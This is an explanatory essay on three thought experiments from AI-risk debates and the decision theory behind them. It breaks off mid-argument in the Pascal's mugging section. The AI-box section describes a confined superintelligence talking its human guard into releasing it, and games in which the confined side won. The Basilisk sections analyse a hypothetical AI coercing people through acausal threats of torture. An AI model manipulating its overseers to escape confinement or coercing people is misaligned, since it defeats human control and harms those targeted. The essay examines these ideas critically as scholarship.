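# Roko's Basilisk, Pascal's Mugging and the AI-Box Experiment: How the Arguments Work and Whether Their Absurdity Counts Against Them

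## The three thought experiments and the ideas behind them

Roko's Basilisk, Pascal's mugging and the AI-box experiment are thought experiments from the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence. They appeared between 2002 and 2010 in the same small circle of mailing lists and blogs. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who founded the community blog LessWrong. Much of the circle's discussion was about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in practically every kind of thinking. Each thought experiment has struck some people as ridiculous and others as alarming.

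The AI-box experiment is the oldest of the three. Suppose engineers keep a superintelligence on sealed hardware, and its only link to the world is a text channel to a human guard. Could it talk the guard into releasing it? In March 2002 Yudkowsky turned the question into a game, and his page of rules (2002) later set a protocol for it. He played the AI in a private chat, while a volunteer played the "gatekeeper" for at least two hours and would collect ten dollars for keeping the AI in. By his own account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, the volunteer let him out.

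Pascal's mugging followed in October 2007. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill so many people that no one could write out the number. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but so many lives are at stake that even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to outweigh five dollars. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. Having forgotten his gun, he offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal an enormous number of happy days in exchange for his wallet. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet however unlikely it is that God exists.

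A LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument known as Roko's Basilisk in July 2010. He suggested that a well-meaning future superintelligence might punish people who had known about the risks to human survival but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. He reasoned that the prospect of punishment would make people give more and so help to bring the AI about. In the popular version, a future AI punishes those who did not help to build it. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to the history of the affair on LessWrong, the name fits because merely hearing the argument supposedly put the listener in danger.

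### What each one was meant to do

In a thought experiment, one imagines a situation, works out what would happen and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) opens its survey of cases with an old example from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagines someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concludes that space is infinite. The argument fails, though the flaw is easy to miss. Space might be a three-dimensional version of a circle, which has a finite length but no edge.

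People use such scenarios for different purposes. The most modest is to refute a general claim, since one coherent case in which something happens is enough to show that it isn't impossible. A scenario can also expose a flaw in a rule. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that when a concept permits obviously absurd conclusions, the concept itself may be flawed. The most ambitious use is to argue that something will actually happen, which requires the scenario to be likely as well as coherent. I think many of the disputes over the three cases come from holding one of them to the standard that suits another.

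The AI-box experiment was meant to refute people who were sure that an AI could not talk them into releasing it. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that people kept proposing to build an AI and confine it until it had convinced them that it was friendly. When he objected that it could manipulate its guards, they answered that they could not imagine anything that would persuade them against their will. The experiment is an unusual thought experiment because people actually played it as a game, with a human standing in for the superintelligence. If even a human can persuade a confident gatekeeper, the gatekeeper's confidence was misplaced, and we don't need a theory of what a superintelligence would say to conclude this. The games don't establish how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

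Pascal's Mugging was aimed at a rule for making decisions and was not meant to persuade anyone to hand over the money. Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do if it strictly followed a certain formal theory of probability and had no human instinct to dismiss the stranger. He said he had no satisfactory answer and put the problem to any philosophers reading. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also describe the case as a problem for expected value theory. They point out that it involves no infinite quantities, so the known paradoxes of infinity cannot explain it. Replying that muggers do not have magic powers does not solve the problem, because everyone already agrees on that. The difficulty is to say which part of the rule should change so that someone who follows it keeps his five dollars.

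Roko meant the Basilisk as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans for AI, but it is the thought experiment that people most often misread. It sounds like a prophecy or a threat meant to raise funds, and editors of the website RationalWiki took it for an advertisement for those plans. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Roko argued that such an AI would resort to blackmail for the greater good, and concluded that nobody should ever build one. His objection depends on a forecast of how the AI would behave, so it fails if the AI would have no reason to punish anyone. Pascal's Mugging doesn't depend on a forecast, and the problem it raises remains even if the mugger turns out to be a fraud.

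### Bets, priors and evidence

The rule at which the mugging takes aim is the standard one for choosing under uncertainty. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results; one then picks the act with the highest total. Suppose a friend offers a bet on a single roll of a die: two dollars to play, fifteen dollars back on a six. One time in six the player ends up 13 dollars ahead, and five times in six he is 2 dollars down. The sum is

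13 × 1/6 − 2 × 5/6 = 0.50,

so the bet is worth fifty cents and refusing is worth nothing. The rule favours playing. (Theorists speak of utility rather than dollars because a thousand dollars matters more to a poor man than to a rich one, and because lives and happy days matter too. For a two-dollar bet the difference is negligible.)

The rule applies to small probabilities in the same way as to large ones. If the die had a million faces and the winning one paid three million dollars, the expected gain would rise to about one dollar, twice that of the first bet, although the player would lose 999,999 times in a million. Many people already feel uneasy about this bet. The mugging takes the same arithmetic much further, because however small a probability the victim names, the mugger can name a stake large enough to outweigh it.

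The probabilities usually come from revising an earlier estimate, called the prior, in light of new evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose it rains on one night in five, so the prior odds of rain last night are 1 to 4, and this morning the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and, because of street cleaning, on 10% of mornings after a dry night. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

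If a neighbour announces every morning that it has rained, whatever the weather, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. A stranger's claim to magic powers is similar, since a fraud would make it as readily as a wizard. Bostrom's mugger insists that his word still counts a little in his favour, which means the ratio is slightly above 1. He may be right, in which case the conclusion depends on the prior probability of his claim. Yudkowsky worried about a formal version of Occam's razor, which gives a hypothesis a higher prior the more briefly it can be stated, because a very brief statement can contain a very large number.

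### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

The Basilisk draws on another part of decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that the rule of choosing the available act with the highest expected utility doesn't specify how to determine what "would happen" if one took each act. This is obvious for a bet on a die, but much less so when somebody else has predicted the choice.

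The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A player is offered a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already studied him, and she put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected him to take only that box. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes.

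*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) supposes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Players who take one box then win $990,000 on average, and players who take both win $11,000. Under causal decision theory, however, players should take both, because an act is judged only by what it causes, and taking a box today cannot affect what the predictor did yesterday. If p is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

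Logical decision theories lead to the opposite verdict. They include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. In all of them, one judges a choice as the output of a procedure that other people may also run or model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor's model of him to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, so it would be silly to plan for a world in which they disagree. Likewise, the player should not plan on taking both boxes and finding the million. His realistic prospects are one box that is very probably full or two boxes of which the opaque one is very probably empty, and he does better with the first.

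Functional decision theory counts a correlation between an act and an outcome only if the outcome depends on the agent's reasoning, as the predictor's forecast does. A rival position, evidential decision theory, counts every correlation, and its adherents choose the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two with an imaginary disease. Smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a deadly cancer. An evidential decision theorist avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking does smoke, because the lesion does not contain a model of anyone's reasoning and abstaining would not remove it.

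Defenders of causal decision theory reply that one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards irrational people. One can always invent a game like that. If a predictor paid a million to everyone who chose the option that comes first in the alphabet, nobody would adopt alphabetical order as a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor pays for what she expects a player to do, however he arrives at it, so anyone can collect by being the sort of person who takes one box. The dispute is mostly about whether that is a fair standard for judging a single decision made after the boxes are already full or empty.

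Most specialists side with the causal theory. Among the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 73% favoured taking two boxes and 21% one box (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). Philosophers as a whole were more divided. Of 1,071, 39% favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and the rest gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. He defends taking both boxes against any predictor who works from ordinary statistical patterns, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, who he thinks would have to simulate the player's thoughts. On some theories of consciousness, the player could not then tell whether he was the real person or the simulation. In that case even a causal decision theorist should take one box, because a simulated choice does cause the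 million to appear.

The same conflict arises when two people are each deciding how to treat the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the opponent is an exact copy of the player. Two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that her move cannot influence her copy's, so she defects for the extra $1,000. Her copy reasons identically, and she ends up with only $1,000. A functional decision theorist reasons that she and her copy will do the same thing, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000. The copy does not have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it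 prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is sure to match one's move nine times in ten. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then earn $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000.

Roko's argument applies this pattern across time. A person alive now thinks about a future AI, the AI later reasons about that person, and this is supposed to link their choices although the two never meet. This would be an acausal threat, which works only because its target predicts the threatener. According to the LessWrong account, even cooperation under timeless decision theory succeeds only if both players follow the theory and both know that they do. Two copies meet that condition trivially, but it is much harder to meet for a human and a machine that does not exist yet.

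### An argument one can neither fault nor believe

The three cases put people in the same predicament. Bostrom's Pascal says "I admit I see no flaw in your mathematics" at the end of the calculations, and after a few more protests he gives up his wallet. Yudkowsky could not name the flaw either, but wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay. Some people who heard about the AI-box games could not believe that anyone had lost ten dollars that way, and wondered whether the tests were fake. Yudkowsky replied that someone who cannot think of an argument that would convince him has merely not found one yet.

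That answer applies equally to a search for mistakes. A reader of Lucretius who doubted that space was infinite might have studied the spear argument all his life without finding the gap in it, because he lacked the geometry needed to see it. His doubt would not have proved that there was a gap. Anyone who finds each step of the mugger's or Roko's argument plausible but the conclusion incredible is in the same position, and has to decide what to do before the search is over. They can act on the conclusion, or they can keep disbelieving it and suppose that one of the steps is false without knowing which.

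## Roko's Basilisk: how the threat is meant to work, and the objections

Other users of LessWrong quickly rejected Roko's argument, but they never agreed on which step was false. People have since objected to almost every part of it. Some objections are much stronger than others, and some refute Roko's original argument but not the popular version.

### Alice, Bob and the argument in steps

The history of the affair on LessWrong explains the threat with two characters: Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will exist later. If Alice leaves Bob a large sum of money, he will do things she likes. Otherwise, he will do things she dislikes. Alice has read his source code and is certain that he will exist, so she knows what he will do. It seems that she has to pay, even though Bob has never sent her a message.

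Whether this works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he is a causal decision theorist, he will reason that Alice has already either paid or not paid, that he can't change this, and that punishing her would be a waste. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he reasons that Alice predicted his behaviour by working through his code, so her prediction and his decision are like two calculators' answers to the same sum. If he were the sort of program that lets her off, she would have foreseen it and kept her money.

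Roko put a superintelligence in Bob's place and the readers of LessWrong in Alice's. His post of 23 July 2010 bore the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", according to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*. Written out in full, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Humanity may one day build a superintelligence that follows CEV, and this AI would want to have existed sooner, because it could have helped people who suffered and died in the meantime.
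2. The AI will follow a logical decision theory, so it will consider how its policy affects people who predicted it before it existed.
3. Some people alive now can predict that policy well enough that what they expect depends on what the AI will really do.
4. These people will give more if they foresee a punishment for not giving.
5. The AI will judge that their extra help is worth more than the punishments cost, counting the suffering of the people it punishes.
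6. The AI will be able to punish them, even if they have died by then.

It follows that the AI will punish people who knew about the risks to human survival and did not donate. Roko thought it would single out people who had considered this argument, since they had the best chance of simulating the AI in their heads. He granted that this would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

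Roko meant this as a case against building such an AI. When a user called Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko answered, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted Yudkowsky to replace CEV with a goal that would bar an AI from using "negative incentives" on people who work to reduce the risks. The exchange appears in the LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*.

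Most people know a version of the argument with the opposite moral. In a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), the Basilisk promises not to torture a copy of anyone who works to bring it about "as fast as possible". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a dilemma in which helping the AI makes humanity obsolete, but not helping it risks eternal punishment.

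Roko's version and the popular version both claim that if people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help. Roko found the punishment intolerable and concluded that people should not build the AI. In the popular version, the listener assumes the AI will be built and concludes that she had better help. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, the websites that describe the Basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it that way.

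Roko's own reaction counts against his argument. The prospect of punishment is supposed to make people help create the AI, but he foresaw the punishment and opposed it instead. If most people reacted as he did, the threat would make the AI less likely to exist, and an AI clever enough to reason about its own past would presumably know that.

### Punishing people for what they have already done

The obvious objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Once it exists, torturing people for their past decisions would use up resources and couldn't make it exist any sooner. Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the Basilisk in a 2014 Reddit statement, which LessWrong reproduces at length.

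He did not think it settled the matter. Someone who cooperates with an exact copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma already accepts that a choice can be worth making because another player predicts it. She cannot dismiss Bob just because his punishment comes too late to cause anything. Being a causal decision theorist is not enough to dismiss the threat either, because this step depends on how the AI reasons. A person who thinks logical decision theories are nonsense might still face an AI that follows one.

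A LessWrong user called Tailcalled doubts that the AI would punish people for what they did before it existed. Tailcalled argues that an AI that begins as a causal decision theorist has a good reason to rewrite itself so that others can rely on its promises and threats. But this reason extends only to "deals that start in the future", because nothing the AI does when it rewrites itself can cause people in 2010 to have given more.

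Tailcalled's comment survives as a quotation in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the fullest defence of the argument, by the LessWrong user Horosphere. Horosphere replies that a logical link to the past would be as useful to the AI as a causal one. This is true of an AI that already takes logical links into account, but Tailcalled's point was that an AI that doesn't has no reason to start. The objection is weaker against the AI Roko originally had in mind, which would be built to Yudkowsky's ideas. Its builders might have given it a logical decision theory from the start.

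### Nobody can check the threat

The other obstacle in Yudkowsky's statement, that Alice must be able to rule out a bluff, is harder to overcome. She had to take Bob's threat seriously because she had his code. Without the code she might still fear him, but Bob would do best to let her believe in the punishment and then not carry it out. Players in the prisoner's dilemma face the same temptation, since each would most like to convince the other that he will cooperate and then defect. Alice can rule out a bluff only if she knows Bob extremely well, and Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knows enough about a future superintelligence to get himself blackmailed, even if he were trying to.

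An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether people can check the AI's policy. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the argument, that the AI gains 10 units of value from each person who helps, and that it loses 1 unit for each person it punishes. Suppose also that 50 people will help whatever the AI actually does, perhaps because the story frightened them or because they wanted to help anyway. If nobody can check the AI's policy, only these 50 will help, and the AI would lose 950 units by punishing the others and gain nothing.

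Now suppose everyone can check what the AI will do, and a genuine threat raises the number of helpers to 200. The 150 additional helpers add 1,500 units and punishing the remaining 800 people subtracts 800, so the AI gains 700 overall. The threat is equally frightening in both cases, but in the second case people's behaviour depends on what the AI will actually do.

| Illustration | Extra helpers if the AI really punishes | Gain | Cost of punishing | Net |
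|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check | 0 | 0 | 950 | −950 |
| Everyone can check, and some give in | 150 | 1,500 | 800 | +700 |
| Everyone can check, and nobody gives in | 0 | 0 | 950 | −950 |
| Ten can check, eight give in, and the AI punishes only the other two | 8 | 80 | 2 | +78 |

The last row is there because the AI need not punish everybody. Roko expected it to concentrate on people who had thought hard about the argument, and if even a handful of them could work out its real policy, it could gain by threatening only them. The objection that people cannot model a superintelligence therefore holds only if practically nobody can.

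That claim seems safe for now. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has its source code or knows which of the many possible designs people will build, if any. Yudkowsky's first angry reply to Roko, in 2010, already depended on this point. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers "in sufficient detail" to give them a motive, then admitted he wasn't sure he knew the sufficient detail himself.

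*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* contains the best answer to this objection. Horosphere argues that most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it tortures anyone, so a human needs to understand only the small part that makes this decision. That part may be no more complicated than the argument for the Basilisk, which humans can follow. People already reason about each other in this way. For example, someone who knows nothing about a shopkeeper's childhood can still be confident that she will not sell at a loss.

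This defence works only if the small part actually controls what the AI does. A superintelligence could follow the human-sized argument, see why a human would find it convincing, and still decline to torture anyone for a reason the human never thought of. Horosphere replies that, under a logical decision theory, the human would then have been mistaken to think the argument sound. That is correct, but it doesn't help the defence. If humans can't tell whether they are making this mistake, they can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and the AI is back in the first row of the table.

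### Refusing on principle

Even someone who could check the threat might refuse to give in, and if the AI could foresee her refusal, it would gain nothing by threatening her (third row of the table). Yudkowsky considers refusal the rational policy. A wiki article also called *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as writing that, according to the decision theories he helped to develop, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats".

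Yudkowsky and Soares work through the reasoning in a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once she starts the program, even she can't stop it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she is a perfect predictor. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running and must decide whether to pay.

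A causal decision theorist pays the blackmailer because the program is already running, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist pays for much the same reason. The blackmailer considers it safe to target them because she knows they reason this way. Both would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional decision theorist compares what happens to people who pay with what happens to people who refuse. The blackmailer foresees which choice her reasoning will lead her to make. If she would pay, the blackmailer sends the letter and she loses $1,000. If she would refuse, the blackmailer never starts the program and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, so she never gets a letter.

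It would be strange to rest all this on a perfect predictor, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, while paying always costs $1,000, so a functional decision theorist refuses as long as e is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09% refusal costs her $900 on average, and she refuses. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and she pays. (The paper prints 0.011% for the second case, which looks like a slip.)

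The imperfect predictor also shows what critics dislike about the theory. Occasionally a refuser does get a letter. She then knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the program is running. She could stop it for $1,000, but she refuses and loses $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to be the sort of person who refuses, and can even take a pill that would make him one, while still insisting that this refusal is a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that these are "odd conclusions", but reply that one cannot have the benefits of being a refuser while planning to pay whenever a letter arrives, because the blackmailer would predict that plan too.

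Soares and Fallenstein show why a firm resolution made in advance doesn't always protect against blackmail. In their "retro blackmail" problem, the potential blackmailer is an AI researcher who has the original source code of a wealthy AI. The AI would like to commit now to refusing all his future demands. If it reasons causally, however, it will conclude that rewriting itself today cannot change the old code he uses to predict its behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory under which the AI could reason that its old code, given the same question, would reach the same conclusion it does now. A person who decides to refuse only after hearing about the Basilisk would need the same theory. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a sceptical account on Freethought Blogs, remarks that "precommitment" is a misnomer here, because timeless decision theory lets one make the commitment after the fact.

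Refusing to give in removes the AI's reason to threaten people only if enough of them refuse. In the illustration, the AI gains 10 units when a person gives in and loses 1 unit when it punishes a person who doesn't, so threatening is worthwhile if more than one in eleven of its targets give in. That threshold falls if the AI loses less by punishing. If it lost only a thousandth of a unit, one target in about ten thousand would be enough. Humans are not that resolute, and a superintelligence might lose very little by punishing them. The impossibility of checking the AI's real policy is a better defence in this respect. When nobody's behaviour depends on that policy, the AI gains nothing by punishing, so even a very small loss is a waste.

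### When both sides can commit themselves

Refusal also relies on the blackmailer being cautious and starting the program only when she expects payment. If she has instead bound herself to start it whatever she predicts, the victim's disposition no longer affects whether the letter arrives. He then loses $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, so by the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares, a functional decision theorist in his position should pay.

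A blackmailer who understands this has a reason to become reckless. Her victims then have a reason to commit to refusing even reckless blackmailers, so that recklessness doesn't work either. The result is a commitment race, in which each side wants to make the commitment that the other has to accept. The familiar example is two drivers heading straight for each other. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash.

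LessWrong's account acknowledges that an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise that leaves it worse off can also bind itself to carry out a threat that does. It still recommends committing never to give in to blackmail as the best general policy, but adds that nobody has yet defined a "blackmail-free equilibrium", a stable set of policies under which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer. Nobody has formally shown that followers of logical decision theories would give in to blackmail either.

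Yudkowsky thinks commitment races only happen between agents who behave like idiots when they meet somebody who seems committed. In his example, he and another player are dividing $10, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages just under $5, which is less than the fair share, no matter who committed first. Yudkowsky averages about $3.33 against such a player, less than the $4 he would get by always giving in, but his policy removes the incentive to make the demand.

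This answer is attractive and seems to apply to the Basilisk. The AI offers its targets only the absence of torture, so its fair share is nothing, and people should give in too rarely for the threat to benefit the AI. But Yudkowsky hasn't proved that the correct version of this reasoning "generalizes across all the cases"; he only says he expects it to. The rule also assumes that both sides can tell what is fair.

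They must also be able to tell a threat from an offer. In 2010, Yudkowsky advised accepting all acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. But Bob rewards Alice if she complies and punishes her if she doesn't, so he is making both an offer and a threat. A natural test is whether Alice would have been better off if Bob had never taken an interest in her. Applying it requires knowing what Bob would otherwise have done, which is clear enough for a stranger with a gun but much less so for an AI whose whole character is open to negotiation.

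Yudkowsky and Soares also do not claim to know that their own theory, functional decision theory, is optimal, or even what being optimal would mean. They have not found a "fair" problem, one whose outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, in which a rival theory does better. But they have no formal definition of fairness. For example, someone could keep a copy of an agent who follows functional decision theory and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. That agent would always lose this game, and others might win it. The game looks rigged, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say in general how to correct for the rigging. So it remains unproved that refusing blackmail is always the best policy, and anyone who dismisses the Basilisk on that ground alone is relying on an unfinished theory.

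### The AI's values, its rivals and its victims

Roko's original AI was supposed to be benevolent, so it would be unlikely to torture anyone. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to the common human values that CEV is supposed to serve. He put the chance that a friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped it at "~0". He added that if he had expected some design to do this, he would have built a different AI.

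Roko could reply that a benevolent AI might accept a small evil to prevent a larger one. If it cares only about the total of happiness and suffering, and a few threats would save millions of lives by getting it built a year sooner, it has a motive to make them. But it is doubtful that humanity on reflection would care only about the total. All that then remains of Roko's conclusion is the advice that nobody should build an AI that would do this, which Yudkowsky accepts. The objection from humane values is strong against the original argument but has no force against the popular version, where the AI may care about nobody and simply want to exist.

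The popular version has a different weakness. It singles out one AI among many possible ones, and another might punish people for having helped the first. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* credits this point to a user called Interstice, who argued that so many possible superintelligences would compete for influence over humans that no one could make an informed decision to obey any of them. Horosphere answers that minds that can threaten people across time should also be able to make agreements across time, so the rivals might settle on a common demand.

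People who take the threat seriously disagree about what it demands, so an AI cannot rely on it to get the behavior it wants. Roko's AI demands donations to reduce the risks to human survival, while the AI of the popular version demands that people build it as fast as possible. Horosphere concludes that a rational believer would speed up AI progress, and says elsewhere that the Basilisk is a reason not to contribute to making AI safe. Someone who obeyed Roko's AI might well slow down Horosphere's.

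This objection doesn't show that the dangers cancel exactly. Someone who believed that the first AI was twice as likely as its rival would still have some reason to obey the first. But she would need good grounds for that estimate, and it is hard to see where she could get them.

Other powerful agents might also want to stop this kind of blackmail. Yudkowsky describes "utility function inverters", agents who extort concessions by threatening to bring about whatever their victims most hate. He thinks sane agents would oppose them, because nobody wants to live in a world where such threats are a normal part of bargaining. Horosphere finds this comforting but inconclusive, because superintelligences might protect each other and leave humans out, much as humans have rules against cruelty to one another and still kill animals in large numbers.

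The final premise, as given in Chivers's passage, is that a perfect copy of a person's mind would essentially be that person. The threat needs this premise because an AI that arrives after its victims have died can only punish copies of them, and many people don't see why they should care about that. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the blogger disagrees with the premise and doubts that he is even the same person as his own future self. A commenter called Owlmirror objects that if the AI can accurately recreate dead people, it can also bring back everyone who died while waiting for it, so the delay did little harm and there is nothing to punish; if it can't, the copy it tortures is someone else.

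The dilemma doesn't cover every case. An AI might be able to recreate only the people who left plenty of records, and the torture of a stranger would trouble a decent person too. More importantly, as the blogger points out, the AI doesn't need copies if its targets are still alive. Doubts about personal identity therefore don't help anyone who expects a superintelligence within her lifetime.

### Whether it could work on people who believe in it

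Horosphere deals with many of these objections by changing the argument. The AI in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* has goals that it can achieve only if it exists, instead of following CEV. It also doesn't have to punish people in every possible future. If torturing copies takes too many resources, it could do so in a small random share of futures, which would use fewer resources while leaving everyone at risk. Horosphere also argues that the threat does influence humans, because the people it already disturbs stay disturbed after reading the counterarguments, and some of them will probably act on their fear.

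Some people do fear the Basilisk. Raemon (2023) wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about it or something like it. This is evidence that the threat frightens people, but not that anybody would carry it out. These people are afraid without having checked anything, so they belong among the 50 in the illustration who help whatever the AI does. An AI would already have any benefit from their fear, so it would gain nothing by torturing anyone.

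The replies to the post did not persuade its author, Horosphere. Judging by Horosphere's answers, one critic said that the post was about arguments and not reality, and another said that worrying about the Basilisk is a bad use of time for anyone but a professional decision theorist. Horosphere responded that in this case arguments might influence reality. Horosphere ideally wanted a proof that the Basilisk is impossible, but would have accepted "a merely very powerful counterargument", and did not think that anyone had supplied one.

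Nobody has proved that the Basilisk fails. According to the post, LessWrong users agree that it will not happen but disagree about why, and none of the objections is decisive. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "so far as I know" the Basilisk does not work. He also said that he was withholding further obstacles in case somebody found a way around them, but an argument that nobody else can examine shouldn't reassure anyone very much. However, Roko's conclusion needs all of its premises to be true, so the objections can make it very improbable even if none is decisive. The premise that humans can verify the AI's policy looks false by any ordinary standard of evidence.

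Horosphere does not dispute that the probability may be low, but argues that even a 0.1% chance of the Basilisk would be far too high to ignore, because nothing matters more to a person under torture than making it stop. The argument then rests on the size of the threatened harm rather than on decision theory or anything particular to the Basilisk, so a person who accepts it has the same reason to fear an AI that tortures everyone who obeyed the Basilisk.

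## Pascal's mugging: the argument and the ways to refuse it

Horosphere's appeal to the size of the harm is a form of Pascal's mugging, which requires only that the stake grow faster than its probability shrinks. Most people refuse to pay, but they disagree about whether the argument goes wrong in the size of the stake, the probability, or multiplying the two.

### Stakes that outgrow their improbability

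Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, which comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, each additional arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows give 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. The observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write that number out in ordinary digits. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, has a fourth arrow. It equals 3^^^3 with the last 3 replaced by 3^^^3 itself.

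This number takes six characters to write, and a short program can compute it. That is a problem for Solomonoff induction, the formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky had in mind, because it treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the prior for every additional bit of length. A hypothesis that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. The mugger's story needs many more than 20 extra bits, because "magic powers" is short only in English. A program would have to specify the laws of the outer universe and the mind of the person running ours.

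Yudkowsky grants all of this in *Pascal's Mugging*. He imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that probability by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

Smaller numbers don't have this effect. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a mugger who offers to save a googol lives, or 10^100. Anyone who thinks the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits to specify can turn him down, since 332 halvings bring the prior to about 10^-100. If he offers to save a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the same answer requires a story about a googol bits long, and no mugger's story is that complicated.

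### Bostrom's smaller numbers

Bostrom's mugger needs much smaller numbers because he uses a negotiating trick. He first offers to return tomorrow with double the contents of the wallet, then with ten times as much, and Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word. When he raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal objects that a man who might repay 100 livres is much less likely to have 20,000. Pascal is sensible to lower his probability as the promise grows.

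The mugger then changes the question. He claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16, and only then does the mugger name the prize. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day. A promise of 10^16 happy days would make it a fair bet, so the mugger offers 10^18:

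10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days,

a profit of 99 days after subtracting the price.

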